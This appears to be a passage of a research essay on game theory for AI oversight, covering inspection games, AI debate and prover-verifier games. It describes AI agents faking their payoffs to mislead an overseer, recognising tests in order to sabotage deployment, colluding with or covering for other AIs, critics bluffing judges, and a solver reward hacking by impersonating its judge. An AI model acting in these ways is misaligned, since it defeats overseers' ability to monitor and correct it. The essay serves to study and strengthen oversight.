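It is hard to say what c would be for an AI system. The overseer can retrain a model or shut it down, but she may not know whether that prospect affects what the model does. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that a system can raise these problems without having real desires, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. *The Argument*, a web page on the limits of evaluation, adds that the strategic choice often originates in the company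 that built the AI or in the training process, rather than in the AI itself. Training can favour models that cheat when unobserved, much as weeding favours weeds that resemble the crop. The threat of shutdown may then deter nothing, because the model isn't weighing it. The zero-sum plan still works in that case because it doesn't depend on deterrence.

### The value of commitment

To use the plan with fewer inspections, the overseer must be able to commit to it as well as know the agent's payoffs. Suppose she knows about the −3 but can't commit to an inspection rate. If she were sure that the agent was honest, she would trust it and get 0 rather than inspect it and get −1. She would stop inspecting, and the agent would then do better to cheat. In the only Nash equilibrium, she inspects a quarter of the time, the agent cheats one time in twelve, and she gets −5/6 on average.

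This is her security level. Without commitment, knowing the agent's payoffs completely has gained her nothing and has left her at more risk, because inspecting a quarter of the time yields −5/6 only if the agent cheats at the equilibrium rate. With commitment, she inspects at almost the same rate and gets about −1/4. The agent's payoff is zero either way. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that this happens in every two-by-two game with the same pattern of preferences, provided that the inspector prefers compliance to a violation at the critical inspection rate. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that in any finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in Nash equilibrium.

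Much of this theory comes from arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In a simple version, the inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the other side can see when the inspector uses it. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none.

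Suppose the inspector inspects on the first day with probability p. A violation that day earns her p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If the other side waits, it can safely violate on the second day whenever she has already used her inspection, which earns her −p on average. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/3. She should therefore save the inspection for the second day two times in three, because nothing deters a violation once she has used it. An overseer with a fixed budget of expert reviews faces the same problem if the AI can tell when the budget has run out.

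Dresher's game is zero-sum. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption because a violation means the treaty has failed, which is bad for the inspector even if she catches it. Maschler also noticed that the inspector can publish her inspection probabilities, but the other side has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word.

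In the two-day example, suppose that a caught violation gives the inspector −1/2 and the violator −1, with the other payoffs unchanged. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector gets −2/3 on average if she can't commit. If she announces that she will inspect on the first day with probability 1/3, the violator complies as long as she hasn't used her inspection, and she gets −1/3 on average. She inspects with the same probability in both cases, so the announcement alone halves her loss.

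*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of these models in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Real inspectors also make mistakes, and *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) analyses committed inspectors who sometimes raise false alarms. False alarms weaken deterrence because an honest agent may be penalised too. If inspections catch 80% of cheats but wrongly flag 10% of honest work, the overseer in the main example has to inspect about 34% of the time instead of 25% to keep the agent honest.

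The overseer could also make the penalty harsher. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the auditor choose how severely to punish, at a cost. In its example, a hospital checks whether employees snoop in patient records, and heavy fines would create a fearful workplace. If each unit of the penalty c cost the overseer 0.01 per task, her total cost of keeping the agent honest would be about 1/(1 + c) + 0.01c. This is lowest at c = 9, where she inspects one task in ten and her total cost is 0.19. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) extends committed auditing to many agents with different payoffs. But all of these savings require her to know something about how much the agents mind the penalty.

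They also require the overseer to keep her word. When the AI has worked honestly for months, each inspection lowers her payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so a manager looking for savings will want to cut inspections. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides when to inspect, with a probability that the other side can verify. For AI, the equivalent would be an automatic random check that staff can't quietly turn off. Blocki and colleagues see it as an advantage that such a policy works when everyone knows it, since good security shouldn't depend on a secret method.

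### Whose payoffs go into the zero-sum game

An overseer can turn a general-sum game into a zero-sum one in two ways, which can lead to different plans. She can keep her own payoffs and assume the agent's are the negative of hers, or she can keep the agent's payoffs and replace her own with their negative.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker gets 1 for hitting any unguarded target and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target A, B or C, and 0 if the attack succeeds. Guarding each target a third of the time minimises the attacker's payoff, but the defender maximises her own guaranteed payoff by guarding A, B and C with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which earns her 6/11 on average whichever target the attacker chooses.

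If the defender is right about the attacker, she can do better than 6/11. She guards the targets almost equally, but C very slightly less, which draws the attacker to C and earns her almost 1. But if the attacker actually cares most about A, the same plan earns her only about 1/3. An overseer who doesn't know what an AI wants can still calculate the plan that guarantees a minimum payoff, but not the one that depends on the AI's payoffs.

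Security agencies have mostly relied on estimates of the attacker's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues discuss systems that scheduled checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on US flights. Neither used zero-sum payoffs, partly because attackers care about things such as propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Both systems assume that the attacker observes the defender's strategy before choosing a target. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, because the best commitment is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The airport checkpoints meet this condition, but the air marshals don't naturally meet it because they have to fly complete round trips.

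### Learning the agent's payoffs by watching it

An agent has a reason to mislead an overseer who starts with the zero-sum plan and hopes to relax once she learns from experience what the agent is like. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, study a follower that acts as if its payoffs were different while the leader learns what to commit to. They show that the follower can efficiently compute the most profitable payoffs to fake. In one of their examples, a follower that would get 0.1 by acting honestly can get 1 by faking its payoffs.

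However, this kind of deception can't leave the leader with less than her security level, which is −5/6 in the inspection game, because she can always play her security strategy. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers a leader who prepares for such deception by committing in advance to a response for each type of follower she might conclude she is facing.

The limit holds only while the follower keeps pretending. An AI agent might behave for months as if it would lose 3 by getting caught, wait until the overseer inspects only a quarter of tasks, and then cheat on every task. On average, she would miss three cheats before catching one. She would lose 30 from those three, which is what she saves over about fifty tasks by inspecting less.

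### What voids the guarantee

A security level is the worst result over the actions in the model, so it doesn't cover actions that the modeller left out. The inspection game assumes that the agent can't tell when the overseer is looking. If it can, it will behave when inspected and cheat otherwise. The zero-sum plan then yields −1 five times in six and −10 the rest of the time, an average of −2.5. An overseer who knows about this ability does best to inspect everything, which yields −1.

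AI systems may well have this ability. Kovařík and colleagues describe an early case in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers to biology questions, recognised that it was probably in a test and answered correctly. They also analyse a company that runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it produces no insecure code, deploys it for 10,000 uses. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant had a fixed 1% chance of sabotaging each task, passing every test would cut the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

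An assistant that can tell tests from real use would pass every test and could then sabotage all 10,000 tasks. The company would learn nothing from the tests about whether the assistant is misaligned. The company still gets some protection if the assistant plans strategically but can't tell the difference. If the assistant sabotages a fraction x of its tasks, it gets through testing with probability (1 − x)^1,000, so it can expect 10,000x(1 − x)^1,000 successful acts of sabotage. This expected number is at most about 3.7, which the assistant reaches by sabotaging roughly one task in a thousand. That is a worst-case guarantee, but it holds only if the assistant can't recognise a test.

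*Understanding the Limitations of AI Evaluation* suggests looking for such gaps by asking whether the method would work on a competent, strategic human who knows about the test. Someone facing the inspection game might try to bribe the inspector or cheat in a way that inspections don't detect, and the table includes neither option.

The overseer can also be wrong about her own payoffs. Suppose an undetected cheat gives her −100, not the −10 she assumed. Inspecting 5/6 of the time then gives her an expected payoff of 5/6 − 100/6, or about −15.8, against an agent that always cheats. With the right number, she would have inspected 98% of the time and guaranteed herself an expected payoff of −0.98. Her mistake raises her expected payoff by 0.15 per task if the agent is honest, but can lower it by nearly 15 if the agent cheats.

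The +1 for catching a cheat is also questionable. The agent that barely minds getting caught cheats on every task if the overseer inspects 90% of the time, and her payoff is −0.1. If she inspects 91% of the time, the agent becomes honest and her payoff falls to −0.91. Under these payoffs, she should prefer an agent that keeps trying to cheat. That might make sense if she is testing a model and learns something from each attempt. In deployment, she has probably confused a good detection record with a good result. Maschler avoids this problem by assuming that a violation is bad for the inspector even when she catches it.

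Finally, the overseer may have miscounted her opponents. If two agents each face the 5/6 plan and their cheating does separate damage, they gain nothing by coordinating, because her guarantee against each holds whatever the other does. But if each agent holds half of a password, two undetected cheats together might reduce her payoff by 100 instead of 20. If both cheat, she misses both one time in 36, and her guaranteed total falls from −1.7 to −3.9. She would do worse if the inspector were itself an AI that covered for the agent, because she would pay for the inspections and still suffer every cheat, for an average of about −10.8.

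AIs that act together resemble a single attacker who can hit several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues also examine this case, and many of their reassuring results don't hold in it. In a relatively large share of the games they generated, the defender's best commitment was no longer a Nash equilibrium strategy, so it mattered again whether the attacker was watching.

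## Debate, where the rules make the rewards opposite

An overseer who treats an AI as a pure adversary assumes that its payoffs are opposed to hers, though she can't see them. In a debate, the designer makes the debaters' payoffs opposed. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

### How the debate game works

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the winner. The debate happens during training. Afterwards the system only has to state its answer, because training has hopefully taught it to give answers that would survive a debate.

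Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins. If she switches to Hawaii, she also loses, because Bali still beats Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument and skips everything else they could have discussed. Strong debaters will pick the points that matter most, so the judge can learn a lot from a short debate.

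Complexity theory makes this idea precise. Suppose the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time. If one AI supplies a solution x for H to check, H can settle the problems in NP, those with quickly checkable answers. If an opponent may then supply an objection y, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, H accepts?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, H can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

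The proof is short because, by a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form. Alice makes the "there is" moves, Bob makes the "for every" moves, and the judge H declares the winner. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. The proof depends on the opposed rewards because the judge hears only one y, which can stand in for all the others only because Bob wants the y that is worst for Alice.

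Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to 100. Alice claims 26, but there are 25. The rules require her to give a count for each half of the range, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. She then has to split that range too, and after about seven rounds she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and test whether 91 is prime. Thirty rounds would be enough for a range of a billion numbers.

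Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The theorem assumes both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where that claim holds.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment that is now mostly of historical interest. A classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random ones. When one player argued for the true digit and another for a false one, each revealing three pixels, the classifier picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

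In this experiment, a search program played both sides, rather than trained models. The researchers decided beforehand which player would be honest, and neither could lie about a pixel. The researchers also compared debate only with random pixels. A single helpful adviser would presumably beat random pixels too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the opposition between the players.

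### Why not reward both debaters for honesty?

Irving and colleagues rejected a rule that rewards both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into it. Such a rule may sound safer than training an AI to be as convincing as possible, but the judge would have to reward statements that look honest, and the debaters could coordinate on lies that sound consistent. Debate relies on Alice pointing out the flaws in Bob's arguments, so it has to reward her for doing so.

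Even small departures from opposed rewards can remove that profit. Suppose a debater notices a serious flaw in the other's answer, but the flaw is hard to explain. If it stays silent, it wins half the time. If it names the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused, and otherwise it wins 55% of the time. If a confused judge declares a draw, worth half a win to each side, naming the flaw yields

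0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545,

so the debater speaks up. Now suppose the designer dislikes confusing debates and makes both sides lose them. Naming the flaw then yields 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, which is less than 0.5, and the debater keeps quiet.

A bonus for good answers can cause the same problem. If both debaters get an extra 0.1 whenever the judge finds no fault with either answer, a debater gets 0.6 for staying silent and still gets 0.545 for naming the flaw. Both changes give AI debaters a shared interest in staying silent about flaws, though they would probably improve a discussion between well-meaning people.

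However, under the opposed rule, a debater that expects to win only 30% of clear debates does better by confusing the judge on purpose if confusion counts as a draw. Making both sides lose when the judge is confused would remove that incentive, but the rewards would no longer be opposed. Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry that a debater that is behind will gamble on a reckless or misleading argument, since this may be its best remaining chance. They suggest that the judge give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. This penalises gambles that make the average score worse and keeps the rewards opposed, provided that the debaters can't break the game so that both win.

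### When the more persuasive side is wrong

The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies what a decision-maker can learn from people who have a stake in her decision and can withhold evidence but can't fake it. If two such people have opposed interests, the decision-maker doesn't need to be clever, because whenever she is about to make a mistake, the one who would suffer from it can show her everything. A mistaken decision therefore can't be an equilibrium.

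Kovařík and Carey get the same result for a simple model of AI debate and show how it can fail. In their model, the answer to a question depends on certain features of the world. On each turn, a debater truthfully reveals one feature, and the judge correctly updates her beliefs. The debaters' rewards are exactly opposed, and a debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, either can reveal them all, and both give the true answer in equilibrium. If they have one turn too few, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

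For example, suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge initially gives each condition an even chance. All ten do hold, but each debater has only four turns. The debater arguing for the claim reveals that four of the conditions hold, and the other talks about irrelevant things. The judge is left with six unknown conditions and gives the claim a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. Both debaters foresee this, so they answer 1/64 from the start. They agree on an answer that is badly wrong, even though nobody has lied and the judge has reasoned correctly.

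Limited time also favours the side whose few best arguments are strongest. If arguments are independent pieces of evidence, the judge can add up their strengths, measured in log-odds. Suppose the side defending a claim has ten arguments of strength 1, the opposing side has three of strength 2, and each may present three. A judge who starts at even odds hears arguments with a total strength of 3 for the claim and 6 against, and ends up about 5% confident in it, whereas the full evidence gives it a probability of 98%.

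In other debates, the judge keeps siding with whoever spoke last, or a dishonest debater wastes time on objections that sound serious and take several turns to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such problems by reversing the speaking order. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But a debate can also fail to track the truth when the speaking order makes no difference, as in the example with ten conditions.

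In a second group of economic models, persuaders decide what to investigate before they know what they'll find, like a company that commissions a study and has to publish the results. Suppose a judge thinks answer A is 70% likely to be right and will pick whichever answer seems more likely. If nobody investigates further, A's advocate is certain to win, so the other advocate orders a decisive test. The test shows the judge the right answer and gives the advocate who ordered it a 30% chance of winning.

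*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that if every persuader can add to whatever information the others provide, competition reveals at least as much as collusion would. The argument is stronger when the persuaders' payoffs are opposed, because any further test that hurts one side on average helps the other, which will then order it. The persuaders can therefore leave the judge uncertain only if no further test would change either side's average payoff.

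This exception depends on the details of the payoffs. Suppose the judge who is 70% sure of A picks A with probability 70%. A decisive test still gives A's advocate a 70% chance of winning, so neither side has a reason to order one, and the judge may learn nothing from the competition. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) show that when the persuaders' tests are independent of each other, the truth comes out in every equilibrium exactly when payoffs are sufficiently non-linear in the judge's beliefs. If there are only two possible truths, it is enough that the persuaders aren't indifferent to what the judge learns. They conclude that most opposed payoffs lead to full revelation.

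These results are encouraging, but they apply to judges who draw correct conclusions from evidence that nobody can fake. Language models can produce plausible arguments for almost anything, and a judge who prefers long answers isn't weighing the evidence correctly. Opposed rewards give one debater a reason to correct the judge, but that debater may lack the time, or the judge may not listen.

### Lies that nobody can locate

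A debater may also know that its opponent is lying and still be unable to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can use fast tests to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding the false claim requires factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If her opponent, Bob, has to challenge one claim, he will probably choose a true one and lose.

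Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. It is a serious objection to the idea that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. The doubly-efficient debate protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out a complete argument that a human could check, but this gives up the main advantage of a short debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the second debater's task. A prover answers the question and splits its claim into subclaims. An estimator then estimates the probability of each subclaim. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. This repeats until they reach something a human can check.

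The estimator in the prime example can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and claims that 90% is too low. If its reward is the truth (1 or 0) minus the estimate, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover can gain on average only if it can locate the flaw better than the estimator can, so the estimator no longer has to find the flaw itself.

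The full protocol has d rounds of splitting and a final human check. In each round it draws answers to the subclaims at random from the estimator's probabilities, combines them, and compares the result with the probability that the estimator gave the parent claim. The final round uses the human's judgement for this comparison. The prover's reward in each round is

stake × direction × (result − earlier probability),

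where the direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's initial probability matches its answer. Adding everything up gives the prover a total of R, and the estimator gets −R.

### The stability condition and the theorem

The protocol needs arguments that tiny errors won't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50.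 A proof with q necessary steps has ρ = q.

Stability limits how well the estimator can hide a lie. If its probability for a claim is off by 0.8 and ρ is 4, it must be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim to stay consistent, and by at least 0.05 one level below that. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover that follows the largest error always has as much to gain at the next level. The estimator therefore gains nothing by lying to a prover that knows the correct answers.

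The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The earlier definition of stability used the conditional probabilities of the subclaims, and the corrected one uses their marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim by itself. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found the mistake and repaired the proof.

The theorem assumes that, for nearly all questions, the prover can find a stable decomposition and knows the answers to all the subclaims in it. The prover commits to a strategy first, and the estimator responds. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of this game, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε measures how far the assumptions may be from holding fully and the equilibrium from being exact.

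The proof combines two bounds. Write h for 1/ρ^(d+1). An honest prover can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least (1 − 2ε)h, whatever the estimator does. If the prover is wrong on a fraction γ of the questions, the estimator has a reply that holds it to (1 − γ)h + εh. In an approximate equilibrium, the estimator's actual reply is within εh of its best one, so the prover gets at most (1 − γ)h + 2εh. The prover must also be within εh of its own best payoff, which means

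(1 − 2ε)h < (1 − γ)h + 3εh,

and therefore γ < 5ε.

The middle step of this argument relies on the zero-sum property. The first bound holds against any estimator, and the second requires only that a good reply exists. But an estimator that plays a nearly best reply nearly maximizes its own payoff, and this limits the prover's payoff only because the estimator's payoff is −R.

Even a small reward from outside the debate can make the argument's bound useless. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, h is 1/256. Suppose the estimator could also gain up to 1/256 from something outside the debate, on a scale where the final round is worth up to 1. The same algebra then gives γ < 1 + 5ε, which rules out nothing. Such an estimator might still stop lies, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

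The assumptions are also demanding. With these numbers and ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees correct answers more than 75% of the time only if the stability and knowledge assumptions each fail on at most one question in 5,120. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows only that a good estimator of that size exists. Constructing it requires the true answers at every step, so real training would have to find the estimator some other way.

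The protocol rejects the prover's argument, even a correct one, if every available decomposition is unstable. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but this rule could exclude a lot of mathematics, where one wrong step ruins a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could hand such claims to a computer proof checker and debate the fuzzier ones.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob either wins by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim to debate next. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, Bob can pick one of those studies at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a lie. In general his chance is at least 1/ρ per round, so over d rounds he catches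 a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If the debate is repeated enough times, he is almost certain to catch one.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. Bob's honest strategy no longer has to fit Alice's particular way of lying, and the guarantee covers each question rather than only an average over questions, as in the older protocol. As with a security level, the opponent's goals don't matter, but the debater with the truth on its side must still aim to win.

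Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. With ρ = 4 and five levels, finding a lie takes about a thousand queries. To do much better, a protocol would have to use some information about how human judgements relate to one another.

### What happens when models train to win

Most early experiments prompted language models to debate without training them to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train them to win. The models debated questions about short stories, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. In a talk on this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers reports that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, and that no other oversight protocol the team tested showed a significant improvement like this.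 But the debaters didn't choose their answers, and half the time the rules made them defend a false one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer to the original proposal. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model on competition mathematics to play both the solver, which proposes a solution, and the critic, which attacks it. A weaker model, whose weights stay fixed, judges whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and if six votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Penalties for long or badly formatted replies mean the rewards don't always add up to exactly one.

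Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, and with a critic it stayed close to its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

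Two percentage points is a small gain. The more useful result is probably that accuracy didn't collapse, because on questions without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. The researchers also played earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other to check for the cycling that can affect training with opposed rewards, and found no clear cycles.

The critic's behaviour shows how strong the opposed rewards were. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic instructed to argue against the solver. We should expect this from the payoffs, because confirming a correct solution makes the solver win. In the 2018 design, both debaters can give the true answer and compete over who supports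 it better, but here a critic that faces a correct solution can win only if the judge makes a mistake.

How much harm this does depends on the judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to bluff, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply offset some of this and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

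Preliminary versions that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. This fits the argument against weakening the opposition between debaters, but it is weak evidence because critics that didn't train alongside the solver did just as poorly. The paper also describes a concurrent project, with easier problems and different models, in which solvers became more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Debate can apparently improve the answers while making the judge's verdicts worse, which may be acceptable if only the answers matter after training.

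Prover-estimator debate has had a less successful trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and debate didn't reliably produce truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may be unable to find an equilibrium with good incentives, even when one exists.

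That may be true, but their experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. They trained the estimator to minimise the squared difference between each probability and the truth, instead of rewarding it with −R. The two players' rewards were therefore not opposed, so the step of the proof that uses the estimator's incentive to limit the prover doesn't apply. The models were also very small by current standards. The result is better evidence about how hard such a system is to build than about the zero-sum game itself.

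The judge's ability relative to the debaters also seems to matter in untrained debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) looks for a measurable condition under which a critic reliably helps. As the Google DeepMind researchers summarise it, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

The judges in all these training experiments were AI models, which may react to arguments differently from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference in debates where each debater was assigned a side and told not to concede. If the same holds for debaters trained to win, experiments with weak AI judges could underestimate how much debate helps a human overseer. They could also miss forms of persuasion that work only on people.

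## Prover-verifier games, where some interests are shared

In a debate, the judge stays outside the game. A prover-verifier game makes the checker a player with its own payoff and needs only one strong AI system. With 1 for success (a correct answer for the verifier, a "yes" for the prover) and 0 for failure, the payoffs are:

| | Verifier answers "yes" | Verifier answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Verifier 1, prover 1 | Verifier 0, prover 0 |
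| The claim is false | Verifier 0, prover 1 | Verifier 1, prover 0 |

The total is always 1 on false claims but 2 or 0 on true ones, which makes the game as a whole general-sum.

The prover is useful only because of the shared interest shown in the first row. If the prover opposed the verifier on true claims too, it could always send noise and the verifier could always ignore its messages, so the value of the game would be the accuracy the verifier can reach alone. The standard requirements for a proof system reflect this. Soundness has to hold against every prover, but completeness requires only that some prover can get the true claims accepted.

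### Why the verifier should move first

Anil and colleagues score each player with a logarithmic loss, which the player tries to minimize. If the verifier answers "yes" with probability p, the prover's loss is −log p on every claim. The verifier's loss is also −log p on true claims, but −log(1 − p) on false ones.

Suppose half the claims are true, the verifier can't judge them alone, and the prover commits to its strategy first. If the prover sends a valid proof whenever one exists, the verifier's best reply is to accept those claims and reject the rest. The prover's loss on false claims grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the prover instead sends the same empty message every time, the verifier can do no better than p = 1/2, and the prover's loss is 0.69 on every claim. A prover that moves first therefore does better by sending the empty message, which hides the truth from the verifier.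 Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of drowning out facts.

If the verifier commits first to accepting only proofs that it can check, the prover's best reply is to supply a valid proof whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier moves first and the players see the claim only afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. If the verifier saw the claim before choosing its strategy, it could choose to always give the same answer, and no method of checking would emerge.

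If both players choose at the same time, a good proof system is a Nash equilibrium, but there are also bad equilibria, such as one where the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nothing useful. Neither player gains by changing alone. The two agents with different file formats faced the same equilibrium selection problem. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, neither the order of moves nor the choice of equilibrium would affect the payoffs.

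The logarithms also make the players less opposed on false claims. Both prefer a constant p of 1/2, where each loses 0.69, to an even chance of 0.1 or 0.9, where each loses 1.20 on average. They therefore share an interest in avoiding extreme values of p, much as debaters who get too little for a draw share an interest in avoiding draws.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images, each containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could process only part of an image, and the prover sent it a location to check. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages to mislead it, but it still made almost no mistakes. In the same test, a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. Its prover had never been rewarded for misleading it, so it had learned to rely on the messages without checking them.

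### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They split the prover's mixed interests into two roles: a helpful prover, rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect and convincing ones. One language model played both roles, depending on its prompt. In each round, the researchers trained a much smaller verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it.

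The helpful prover corresponds to the cooperative row of the payoff table, and the sneaky prover corresponds to the opposed row. The designer has to know the right answers to reward either role, so the method is limited to questions with known answers unless the skill carries over to other questions.

The experiment used grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family, so its numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to be correct, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them less accurately. Training against the small verifier kept solutions about as easy to judge as they were at the start, while the prover became much better at mathematics. But this prover answered only about 60% of the problems correctly, against 80% for the one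 trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The sneaky prover's errors also became harder to spot for the verifier and, in a pilot study with some design flaws, for people. Training a robust verifier this way therefore also produces a model skilled at deception, and the developer has to keep that model under control.

Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers caution that poorly chosen training settings could also explain these failures.

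Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by first training a solver only to be correct. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, while a sneaky translator tries to get wrong answers past the verifier. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and its translated solutions got 56.9%. A prover trained in the older way got 22.3%.

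That comparison probably overstates the benefit. The older kind of prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may also have lowered its score. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The new design also changes who is in conflict. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, so both translators then work against the verifier.

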